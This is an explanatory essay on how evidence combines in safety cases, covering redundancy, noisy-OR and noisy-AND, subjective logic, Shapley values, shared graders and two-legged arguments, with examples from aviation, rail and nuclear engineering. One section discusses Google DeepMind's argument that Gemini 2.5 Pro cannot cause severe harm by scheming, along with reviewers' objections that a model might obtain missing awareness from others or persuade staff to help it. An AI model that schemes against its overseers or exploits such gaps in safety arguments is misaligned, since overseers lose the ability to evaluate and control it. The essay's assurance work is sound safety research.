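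### When a second item is protection and when it is padding

Alternative items protect a case only if a fault in one is likely to leave the other intact. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a developer showing that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run. The developer tests the program and also uses static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Each method rules out some of the ways the claim could be false. If testing gives 95% confidence, static analysis gives 90%, and they fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

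If static analysis rules out only what testing has already ruled out, the combined confidence is still 95%. The combined confidence is more uncertain when the evidence is weak. Two items that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all. If they are independent, they give 74%. A developer who reports two results without explaining how they overlap has told the reviewer little about their combined strength.

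Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by the assessor's confidence that the methods are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the total falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, below the figure for testing alone. A sound second result shouldn't make the first less convincing, so this figure works better as a warning against relying on unproven diversity than as an estimate of how likely the code is to be clean.

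For E1 and E2, a reviewer can ask the developer to name a plausible mistake in the task suite that the expert trial would have exposed. For example, the suite's tasks may be too artificial, in which case a trial on realistic systems would provide real protection. If the experts only repeated the suite's tasks by hand, E2 adds little, and the reviewer should count the two as roughly one item.

Even real redundancy can weaken over time. The team behind E1 might stop updating its tasks because E2 exists, while the team behind E2 runs fewer sessions because E1 exists. Each decision is reasonable if the other test stays as it was. The developer can make this less likely by telling both teams that {E1, E2} is a blocking set.

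### Google DeepMind's either-or argument

A published case for a frontier model has the same structure. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. An external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), describes the argument as having two branches. One is a premise about harm: a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances and how to use it. The other is a claim about Gemini, that it lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence for this is its poor performance on test tasks. In short:

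harm needs both, and (the model lacks stealth or the model lacks awareness)

If later tests showed that the model was well aware of its situation, the argument would still hold as long as the model was poor at stealth. It would also hold if the model proved good at stealth but had little awareness of its situation. The argument fails without the premise that harm needs both abilities, so that premise is a blocking set by itself. Google DeepMind supports the premise with published research and its own threat modelling, not with tests of the model, so a reviewer who only reran the tests would not examine it.

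The premise contains two claims, and separating them changes the result:

(harm needs stealth and the model lacks stealth) or (harm needs awareness and the model lacks awareness)

The safety case now doesn't depend on any single entry. The external reviewers object that harm might not require awareness, because a user or another program might give the model the information it lacks. The model's lack of awareness would then offer no protection, and the case would depend on its lack of stealth alone. The reviewers also object that a model without stealth could do harm openly if it persuaded staff to go along with it. Either objection would remove the redundancy, and the two together would leave the top claim unsupported.

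Some safety specialists distrust either-or arguments. Guidance for Claims Arguments Evidence discourages them because a reader often needs both sub-claims to be confident enough, and the external reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind argue for both. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the idea that "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other". An either-or rule lets a developer finish one branch and claim the conclusion while leaving the other almost empty, even though the second branch was meant as a backup in case the first proved wrong.

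The reasoning is still valid if the model does need both situational awareness and stealth. If a burglar needs both a key and an alarm code to get in, a guard only has to show that he lacks one of them. Requiring the safety case to show that the model lacks both abilities would also make it harder to support. If each finding had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the other, the chance that at least one was right would be 99%, but the chance that both were would be only 81%. Under the stricter rule, the case would fail as soon as the model gained situational awareness, even if it remained very bad at stealth.

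But the stricter argument, which requires showing that the model lacks both abilities, can rely on a weaker premise. The developer then has to show only that harm through scheming needs at least one of them. This is worthwhile when the premise about harm is in more doubt than the test results, as the reviewers' objections suggest it may be here. Bloomfield and Rushby keep some of the benefit of redundancy by requiring both branches to be sound before accepting the conclusion, then counting the second branch as a reason for greater confidence in it.

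## Measuring how much each item matters

The removal test shows only whether the top claim is still supported without a given item, which is too coarse for some audits. In the invented case, the top claim is supported without the task suite (E1) as long as the expert-run trial (E2) is in place. It would also be supported without a brochure about the developer's offices, but a reviewer should rank the task suite above the brochure. She can get a finer measure by estimating her confidence in each item, calculating the resulting confidence in the top claim, and seeing how much that changes when she changes one input. She can also score each item without estimating anything, by counting the combinations of evidence in which removing it would leave the top claim unsupported.

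### Passing confidence up the argument

Confidence here is a number between 0 and 1 for how sure an assessor is that a claim is true. The simplest rule for passing it upwards comes from Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, who want every argument step to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if all its sub-claims are. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the parent claim is their product:

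c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Repeating the multiplication up the tree gives the confidence in the top claim. This confidence falls quickly in a long case. For example, twenty claims at 98% each give about 67%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the same drop with verbal ratings, and suggest that 15 to 25 "high" ratings might combine to "medium".

For steps that aren't deductive, they add up the doubts about the sub-claims, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Twenty doubts of 2% add up to 40%, which leaves confidence of at least 60%. They describe this rule as sound but often very conservative. A reviewer who also doubts the step itself should add that doubt to the sum. Unlike the product, the sum doesn't require the sub-claims to be independent.

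Neither rule can express "E1 or E2". Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use a Bayesian network, in which software calculates the probability of each claim from the probabilities of whatever supports it. They give each item two numbers. The first, x, is the assessor's confidence in the item itself, for example that engineers ran a test correctly and recorded what happened. The second, v, is the link strength, or how strongly the item would support the claim if it were correct. When each item supports the claim independently, they combine the items with a function called noisy-OR:

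1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × …

The leakage, k, is the confidence an assessor would have in the claim without any of this evidence. If k is zero and both links have full strength, the formula for two items reduces to b + c − bc, which is the rule for alternative support in the previous section.

Their example is a claim that a complex algorithm is correct, supported by tests and a formal proof. The assessor is 90% confident in the test results but gives them a link strength of only 0.17, because no practical amount of testing could cover every state the algorithm might reach. The proof would settle the matter if it were right, so its link strength is 1.0, but nobody has fully reviewed it and confidence in it is 50%. With no leakage, the combined confidence is:

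1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1.0) = 1 − 0.847 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58

If an expert reviewed the proof and raised confidence in it to 0.9, the total would rise to about 0.92. If the engineers made the test results completely certain, it would rise only to about 0.59. So the time should go into the proof, as Hobbs and colleagues conclude, even though the assessor trusts the tests more.

Two numbers for each item are useful in an audit because each requires a different kind of checking. Reading test logs can change x, but it can't make a small set of tests cover more of the algorithm. If v is keeping the total low, a reviewer could spend a month reading logs and barely change the conclusion.

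When a claim needs all its supports, Hobbs and colleagues use noisy-AND:

(1 − k) × (1 − (1 − x₁)v₁) × (1 − (1 − x₂)v₂) × …

Here k is the doubt about the parent claim that remains even if every sub-claim is certain. In their example, the parent claim is that engineers have dealt with a system's hazards, and the sub-claims are that they identified all the hazards and mitigated each one. The example sets k at 0.1, so confidence in the parent claim can't exceed 0.9. The link strength now controls how necessary each sub-claim is. Losing all confidence in a sub-claim reduces confidence in the parent to zero if the link strength is 1, and halves it if the link strength is 0.5. The version record (E3) needs a link strength of 1, because the case fails without that record.

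Combining E1 and E2 with noisy-OR and the rest with noisy-AND gives the 80% calculated in the first section. This assumes full links, no leakage and 0.9 confidence in each item. Raising confidence in E3 by one percentage point raises the total by 0.89 points, while the same increase for E1 raises it by 0.08, so by this measure E3 matters 11 times as much as E1. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but E1 and E2 are not independent because they share a grader.

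### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A confidence of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is evenly split or that there isn't any. Subjective logic keeps these apart by giving each claim an opinion made up of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. Herd and colleagues use it to calculate confidence across a whole safety argument. When an assessor can count r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, the opinion is:

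b = r / (r + s + W)
d = s / (r + s + W)
u = W / (r + s + W)

W sets how much evidence it takes to reduce uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. At that value, 49 observations for the claim and 49 against it give belief and disbelief of 0.49 each, and uncertainty of 0.02. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. A reviewer would investigate the conflict in the first case and ask for evidence in the second.

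Herd and colleagues match each kind of argument step to an operation on opinions. They multiply opinions when a claim needs all its supports, and use the corresponding "or" operation when it needs only one of several different sub-claims. When two sources address the same claim independently, they use cumulative fusion, which has the same effect as pooling the observations. For sources A and B:

b = (b_A × u_B + b_B × u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A × u_B)

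Another operation, conditional deduction, derives an opinion on a claim from the opinion on the evidence below it. The assessor states how strongly she would believe the claim if the evidence were sound and if it were not, so an auditor can challenge the strength of each step.

In the worked example, each step gives its conclusion 0.95 belief if its premise is true and total disbelief if the premise is false. Even with complete belief in every item of evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty added by the steps. When belief in the three items is a more realistic 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the top claim has belief of 0.74, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21.

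One goal in the example has no evidence. It is supposed to strengthen a neighbouring goal through redundancy, but fusing its opinion of complete uncertainty with the neighbouring goal's opinion leaves the latter unchanged. A reviewer would therefore have to look at that branch, not just the top-level figures, to find out that the backup has no evidence.

The choice of operation matters most when results conflict. Suppose E1 gives the claim that the model lacks the skill a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while E2 gives the same claim a disbelief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The simplest "or" operation gives a belief of 0.9 + 0 − 0 = 0.9, the same as E1 alone. Fusion gives belief and disbelief of about 0.47 each. Even fusion is too favorable to the developer, because demonstrating a skill is stronger evidence than failing to find it.

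### Three scores for the invented case

The other approach treats the top claim as either supported or not, with no estimates of confidence. It needs only the formula "(E1 or E2) and E3 and E4".

An item's removal effect is how much the claim's score falls when the item is removed, where a supported claim scores 1 and an unsupported claim scores 0. The effect is 1 for E3 and for the record of how testers worked with the model (E4), and 0 for E1 and E2.

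Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. If the four items arrive one at a time, exactly one of them completes the support for the top claim and gets the credit. An item's Shapley value is the share of the 24 possible orders in which it gets the credit. E1 completes the support only if E3 and E4 have arrived and E2 hasn't, which happens in two orders, so its value is 2/24, or 1/12. E2 has the same value. E3 and E4 share the other 20 orders equally, so each gets 10/24, or 5/12.

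Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility in 2004. An item scores 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the item became decisive. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. E3 and E4 are already decisive, so they score 1. E1 and E2 each become decisive once the other is removed, so each scores 1/2. In a safety case, an item's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest blocking set that contains it.

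| Item | Removal effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, task suite | 0 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| E2, expert trial | 0 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| E3, version record | 1 | 5/12 | 1 |
| E4, record of testers' methods | 1 | 5/12 | 1 |

The brochure would score zero on all three measures, so only the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility distinguish E1 from an irrelevant item.

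An auditor would use each score for a different purpose. If the developer refuses to hand over an item, she needs the removal effect to see whether the claim stands without it. To see how close the case is to depending on an item, she needs the degree of responsibility. A score of 1/2 means that one other failure would make the case depend on the item. She can use the Shapley value to divide effort among the items, such as 12 days of checking, when she has no other reason to favour one. E3 and E4 would get five days each, and E1 and E2 one day each.

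A reviewer should score groups of interchangeable items as well as single ones. Removing E1 and E2 together has an effect of 1, the same as removing E3, because the top claim has no support if both tests are removed. Adding up the Shapley values of E1 and E2 is misleading because it suggests that testing provides only a sixth of the support. The sum becomes more misleading if the developer adds a third interchangeable test. Each test's Shapley value then drops to 1/30, so the three together account for only a tenth, although the case still needs at least one of them. Each test's responsibility also drops to 1/3.

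None of these scores reflects how likely an item is to be wrong. A reviewer who has confidence figures for the items can use them to calculate a removal effect. If confidence in each item is 90%, removing E2 reduces confidence in the top claim from 80% to 73%, and removing E3 reduces it to zero.

### How far an input can change

A small error in an item is more common than its total loss. A reviewer therefore also wants to know how wrong an item could be before the conclusion changed. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, work this out from a fault tree that has a probability for each failure. They raise one probability at a time until the whole system exceeds its permitted failure rate, and then calculate:

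(highest tolerable probability − current probability) / current probability

The failure with the lowest result is the most sensitive, because it has the least room to grow relative to its present size.

They apply this to the brakes of a hypothetical aircraft. The chance that a fault in the control unit causes a loss of braking commands must stay below 33 in a million per flight, and is currently about 1.5 in a million. One possible cause is a monitor that wrongly reports a failure, which has a 0.8 in a million chance of happening. That chance could rise to about 32 in a million before the limit is reached, an increase of 39 times its current value. Another possible cause is an electronics failure in one of the unit's two channels. This is nearly 190 times as likely as the monitor fault, but its probability could rise to about 14%, an increase of 965 times its current value, because the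 other channel would take over. The monitor, which has no such backup, is in the same position as E3, and the electronics are in the same position as E1.

Jaradat and colleagues record each limit in a "safety contract" linked to the relevant claim in the safety argument. The contract guarantees that the system will meet its target as long as the failure's likelihood stays within its limit, no other failure becomes more likely, the failures remain independent, and the logic of the fault tree doesn't change. If new data show an increase that stays within the limit, an engineer updates the figure and leaves the argument unchanged. If the likelihood exceeds the limit, the contract is broken and the link shows which claims to revisit.

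The monitor's margin assumes that nothing else gets worse, which is easy to overlook. A switch stuck between positions can also cause a loss of braking commands by itself, and its probability could likewise rise by about 31.5 in a million before the total reached the limit. If both probabilities rose by that much, the total would be about 64 in a million, almost twice the limit, although each increase would look acceptable on its own.

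In the invented case, suppose the developer's policy requires 70% confidence in the top claim, and each item starts at 0.9. Confidence in E3 can fall to about 0.79 before the case misses the target, while confidence in E1 can fall to zero because E2 alone keeps the total at 73%. If the policy required 75%, the limits would be about 0.84 for E3 and 0.26 for E1. An aircraft manufacturer may be able to base such numbers on failure rates from years of service, but a reviewer of an AI model will usually have to rely on somebody's judgement, for example that a version record is "90% likely" to be right.

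### What happened when NASA tested the methods

In the most thorough criticism of these calculations, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used subjective logic or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each proposal's worked example, and succeeded for ten. They then altered the examples to see whether the method would give an implausible answer, keeping the original rules and weights where possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing it.

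They found such an answer for nine of the 12. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and they judged the example in the third, an earlier proposal by Hobbs and Lloyd for noisy-OR and noisy-AND, unsuitable for the purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all 12 could give implausible results, which is a stronger claim than the one in the NASA report.

In six of the methods, good evidence could hide a serious gap. One of Graydon and Holloway's altered cases has 21 hazards, each with its own evidence. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score for the whole case fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still rated it acceptable. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell to 0.079, and the method rated the case unacceptable. How important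 an item appears to a reviewer can therefore depend on how the developer happened to divide up the diagram.

Another example concerns a scanner that must not expose people to too much radiation. The argument for its safety is that either the software works as intended or a timer will cut off the beam. Graydon and Holloway supposed that the software was supported by a strong mathematical proof but then failed a test. The method, an early use of subjective logic, assigned 49% each to belief and disbelief in the software, and still gave 90% belief that the scanner was safe. Adding a weak code inspection that found no problems made belief in the software exceed disbelief again. In practice, engineers would have to find out why the test failed, but someone who saw the 90% figure might decide not to investigate.

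The most important result for ranking evidence concerns an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell from 90% to 86%. A reviewer who relied on that calculation would rank the hazard list among the least important evidence, although eliminating the listed hazards does little to show that a system is safe if the list omits most of them.

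They also found little evidence that the methods were accurate. One team had compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up the method and to test it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate, but the survey didn't test whether it did. Few of the papers explained how to turn a result into a decision, so a reader who calculated 80% confidence wouldn't know whether that was enough to release the system.

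Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system without much better evidence that the methods work, though they don't claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong. They suggest testing whether different people get similar answers from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents.

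### Using ratios, and other replies

Graydon and Holloway accept that the implausible results might be rare and that the methods might usually work, but they say that showing this would take studies of typical assessors and typical arguments. They also reject the idea that a doubtful number is better than none, because readers may trust a precise figure more than an equally doubtful opinion in words.

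Bloomfield and Rushby respond by relying less on the numbers. They first check that the argument is sound, which should prevent the scanner example, because a failed test would be an unresolved doubt and the case would stop there. They also use Bayesian networks only within individual steps. However, they accept rough numbers for finding weak points in an unfinished case. An assessor can enter exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, and change them to see which have the largest effect.

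Hobbs and colleagues make a similar defence. They treat confidence figures as starting points to adjust, not as accurate measurements, and they compare ratios of confidence instead of absolute values. It then matters less whether the top claim deserves 80% or 60%, as long as the comparison identifies the right item.

In the invented case, if the reviewer lowers her confidence in every item from 0.9 to 0.7, confidence in the top claim drops from 80% to about 45%. E3 still matters more than E1, but about four times as much instead of 11 times. The order of the items is therefore more reliable than the ratio between them, and both are more reliable than the confidence in the top claim.

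Ratios don't help when the formula is wrong. In the example of the incomplete hazard list, the calculation gets the comparison wrong too, and better estimates wouldn't fix it. Graydon and Holloway recommend trying extreme cases on any new method, which takes only a few minutes. If a reviewer sets confidence in E3 to zero and the total stays above zero, as it would with a weighted average, she knows not to use the tool's rankings. She has less to lose than a regulator who uses the total to approve a release. A poor ranking may only waste her time, but it could also lead her to skip the one record that would have changed the conclusion.

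### What practitioners do

People who write and review safety cases professionally mostly don't use these calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 of them, who had an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance and came from industries including cars, defence, aviation and rail. Diemert and colleagues recruited them through their own professional contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole field.

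All 19 used some form of review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 looked for defeaters, and nine used checklists. Five described going through an argument step by step and asking whether each claim followed from the ones below it. One said that looking for defeaters had uncovered about 25 problems that a product's earlier safety cases had missed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. Another thought that people in the field trusted peer review too much.

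Only two respondents had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who didn't know the method might trust the result. Others doubted that anyone could turn a judgement about evidence into a reliable figure, or worried about having to defend "86% confidence" to a regulator. The one supporter found that experts gave more useful answers when shown a provisional figure and asked to correct it.

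Thirteen of the 19 also said that extra work was a barrier to assessing confidence by any method. The Bayesian method that Diemert and colleagues describe needs at least two numbers for each claim or item of evidence, so an industrial case with 500 of these would need about 1,000 numbers. Someone would have to choose each number, and an outside reviewer would then have to decide whether to believe it.

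## When items of evidence share a source

Noisy-OR and most similar formulas assume that finding one item wrong gives no reason to doubt another. In the invented case, that assumption fails for the task suite (E1) and the expert-run trial (E2), which share a grader.

Items of evidence are correlated if they tend to be wrong together. A reviewer measures this by comparing the chance that both are wrong with the chance expected if their errors were unrelated. If two items, E1 and E2, are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time. If both are instead wrong 5% of the time, the second item adds much less than it appears to.

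Correlation is different from redundancy. E1 and E2 would be redundant even with separate graders. The version record (E3) and the record of how testers worked with the model (E4) aren't redundant, but their errors would be correlated if one careless employee had written both. Correlated errors are harmful when one item is supposed to substitute for another. Here the case needs both records, so the correlation would help the developer slightly. If each record is wrong 10% of the time, both are right 81% of the time when their errors are unrelated and 90% of the time when their errors always coincide.

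Agreement between two test results doesn't prove that their errors are correlated. Two tests may both find that a model lacks a skill because it does lack it, or because they share a bad grader that misses it. A reviewer can't tell which by comparing the scores. She would learn more by running both tests on a model known to have the skill and counting how often both miss it.

Herd and colleagues use a definition that is easier to apply from the paperwork, calling two opinions independent if the sources of evidence behind them don't overlap. They distinguish this from statistical independence. They combine independent opinions by cumulative fusion and dependent ones by averaging. If belief in each test is 0.9 and uncertainty is 0.1, cumulative fusion raises belief to about 0.95, while averaging leaves it at 0.9. Neither method quite fits E1 and E2, which share a grader but not everything else.

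### Two tests and one grader

Suppose a test "clears" a model when the result indicates that the model lacks the skill. Each test has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a model that has the skill, and always clears a model that lacks it.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the model is incapable than if it is capable. For one test that clears the model, the ratio is 1/0.1, or 10. For two independent tests that both clear it, the ratio is 1/0.01, or 100.

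Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the grader has a fault that makes both tests clear a capable model. Each test is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so with a working grader it must be wrong about 5.26% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.10). The chance that both tests wrongly clear a capable model is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.0526

The likelihood ratio is 1/0.0526, or 19. If the reviewer began by thinking the model equally likely to be capable or incapable, she would reach these conclusions:

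| Tests that cleared the model | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 9.1% |
| Two, independent | 100 | 1.0% |
| Two, with the shared grader | 19 | 5.0% |

The second test is still worth having because it nearly halves the remaining risk. But a reviewer who multiplied the two ratios as if the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

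More tests with the same grader would barely help. A third test would reduce the chance that the model is capable from 5.0% to about 4.8%, and even 100 tests would leave it there, because a faulty grader would clear a capable model every time. A third test with its own grader and a 10% error rate would reduce the chance to about 0.5%. Establishing that the original grader works would help more, reducing the chance to about 0.3% with only the two existing tests, because it would rule out the 5% chance that the grader is faulty.

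The first section gave a 99% chance that the evidence supports the top claim once the reviewer has found E3 and E4 sound. That estimate was too high. If E1 and E2 are wrong together 5.3% of the time, the chance is about 95%.

### Removing the grader instead of a test

Removing E1 and E2 together shows that the case needs at least one of them, but a reviewer might think two tests are unlikely to fail at once. She has to remove the grader to find out whether one fault could invalidate both.

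This is the removal test with a different list. For each item, she writes down the people, tools, datasets, models and assumptions that it relies on. She then picks one of these sources, treats every item that relies on it as unreliable, and judges the top claim again. If G stands for a working grader, the invented case needs:

G and (E1 or E2) and E3 and E4

So the blocking sets are {G}, {E3}, {E4} and {E1, E2}. The grader is load-bearing, although the developer never listed it as evidence.

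She shouldn't assume that a fault in a shared source invalidates every item that relies on it. If the experts in E2 also read each session and recorded their own verdicts, a grader fault would affect the reported score but not the verdicts, and E2 might still count as evidence. The developer can also address the dependence on the grader without repeating either test, by having people re-mark a sample of the transcripts.

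In a larger case, one source can affect more items than a reviewer would think to remove together. In the earlier example, each of the ten claims has two interchangeable tests, so undermining a claim seems to require both of its tests to fail. If one contractor wrote all 20 tests, removing that contractor's tests together shows that a single cause could undermine all ten claims.

### One approver in a railway safety case

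Hobbs and colleagues became interested in shared sources after a company issued a safety case and then found that some of its test equipment was out of calibration. The discovery cast doubt on every test that used the equipment. Those tests were in different branches of the argument, and a tree diagram has no lines between branches to show what the branches share.

To look for such links before a case is issued, they built an "artificial, but realistic" example about a computer that helps to drive a train. The computer reads the train's speed, position and permitted travel distance, then applies power or brakes. A separate monitor does a rougher calculation and stops the train if the computer gives an unsafe command. The safety case has 58 claims, five argument strategies and 42 items of evidence.

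Hobbs and colleagues tagged each item with details such as who produced and approved it, which equipment they used, when it was submitted and approved, and its page count. They also recorded whether the approver had reviewed the content or only confirmed that colleagues had followed the right process. They then wrote a program to search for unapproved documents, approvals that came too quickly, and people who had approved many documents in a short time.

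The program flagged a 29-page verification report because its approver, Jane Green, had signed it off 2 hours and 52 minutes after the engineer submitted it, which the program classed as too fast for a full review. It then lowered confidence in everything else she had approved. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%, because she had approved almost all the verification reports.

That figure is less precise than it looks because Hobbs and colleagues don't specify how much the program lowered confidence in each report. A report approved hastily may also still be correct, and a competent engineer might well read 29 pages in under three hours. The finding that most of the verification evidence relied on one person's review is more useful. An auditor could follow up by asking a second engineer to review a few of the reports Green approved.

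Adding the tags by hand was tedious, especially the dates and times. Hobbs and colleagues expect a real company to avoid most of this work by linking each item to its existing document storage system, which would normally hold the names, times and page counts. They also suggest that a large language model could search for suspicious patterns. They haven't yet tried the method on a real safety case or on one with more than 105 elements.

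It is also hard to know when to stop tagging. Hobbs and colleagues ask whether to include the supplier of each piece of equipment, and then the supplier of its components, and call the list "potentially endless". A reviewer can shorten the list by ignoring any source that only one item relies on, since removing that item already shows the effect of losing the source. She can also stop tracing a source once she finds that the top claim would still hold if every item relying on that source were removed.

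Staff can also defeat the search by waiting two days before approving a report they haven't read, so that the times look plausible. The program can find only what somebody has tagged. A serial number is easy to record, but two teams may share a mistaken belief about how attackers work without either writing it down.

### Arguments with two legs

Engineers call an argument "two-legged" when two separate lines of reasoning support the same claim. The British nuclear industry used one for the software that protects the Sizewell B power station. One leg relied on the quality of the software's design, and the other on an evaluation of the finished product.

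Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds. Their paper, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, is a later version of their *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003). They separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions behind it. For example, if a protection system responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, assuming that the test demands resemble real ones. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't remove the added doubt.

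A second leg can help if it relies on a different assumption. In one of their examples, each leg leaves 10% doubt even when its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg then gives 81% confidence in the claim. With two legs, the doubt is at most:

a(1 − r) + r

Here a is the 10% doubt that remains when an assumption is true, and r is the chance that both assumptions are false.

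| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

In the top row, the second leg adds no confidence. The figures are conservative because Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as false whenever both assumptions are false, and add no extra confidence when both legs are sound. If they instead treat two sound legs as proof of the claim, and the assumptions are independent, confidence rises to 97.2%.

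Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind an argument's two legs are usually independent. If a team discovers that its tests didn't represent real use, it has reason to wonder whether it also misunderstood something the other leg relies on. The two legs can therefore be correlated even if they share no tool or dataset. They also cite research on measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century despite having many independent groups to check one another.

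A developer can try to design the second leg around the known weaknesses of the first, so that the two are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be possible, but expect it to require weaker assumptions and therefore more evidence.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a two-legged argument in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In one leg, engineers test a system many times, and an "oracle" decides whether each response was correct, as the grader does in the invented case. In the other, they verify mathematically that the system meets its written specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, because both come from somebody's understanding of what the system should do.

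The second leg often helps. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt that the system is reliable enough, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give about 1.4%, which understates the doubt by a factor of three.

In another example, adding a second leg lowers confidence. Before any evidence, confidence in the system is about 80%. A successful verification alone raises it to 96.59%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.71%, so adding the successful verification to the tests increases the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

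A successful verification can be evidence of a bad specification. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system will pass when the specification is wrong. In this example, a system checked against a correct specification passes only about 1% of the time, so a pass raises the probability of an incorrect specification from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. A bad specification also makes a bad oracle more likely, and a bad oracle would explain why 10,006 tests found no failures.

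Even a single favourable result can reduce confidence. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce it from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a defective oracle becomes a more plausible explanation for the absence of failures.

Littlewood and Wright chose numbers to show that these results are possible, and accept that some of the numbers are unlikely to match any expert's real beliefs. They take no position on how often such results occur in practice. They couldn't find an example in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and suspect that their model rules this out.

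In the invented case, confidence in the top claim still rises when E1 and E2 both clear the model. But the chance that the grader is faulty also rises, from 5% to 9.5%, because a faulty grader always clears the model and a working one doesn't always. A reviewer should be particularly suspicious if the grader marked every attempt as a failure, including attempts at tasks that much weaker models can do.

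### Whether varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence, all else being equal. In 2002 and 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged this thesis with a mathematical model in which two favourable reports from one instrument could be more convincing than one from each of two instruments.

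Their result depends on the assumption that an unreliable instrument gives random answers. If one instrument gives two favourable reports, it is less likely to be answering at random, so the second report makes the first more credible. With two instruments, each gives only one report, so neither instrument's reliability is checked in this way.

Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction, and that a biased instrument would give the same wrong answer twice. When the model includes this bias, fully independent sources confirm more than fully shared ones. The thesis still has exceptions when sources are only partly independent, but in his model these arise only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

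Claveau and Grenier find in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the exceptions extend to sources that are probably reliable. The paper distinguishes between using separate sources and testing separate predictions of the hypothesis, and in its basic comparisons only using separate sources always confirms the hypothesis more.

A numerical example using their formulas shows why. Suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. Each of its predictions comes true 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A laboratory is 90% likely to be reliable, 5% likely to report success whatever happens, and 5% likely to report failure whatever happens. After two reports of success, the chance that the hypothesis is true is:

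| | Same prediction tested twice | Two different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 71% | 62% |
| Two independent laboratories | 79% | 85% |

If one laboratory tests two unlikely predictions and reports that both came true, the result is less convincing than if it had tested only one. Two such predictions would rarely both come true, so the reader has more reason to suspect that the laboratory always reports success. If a different laboratory tests the second prediction, that explanation requires both laboratories to be biased, and testing a different prediction makes the result more convincing.

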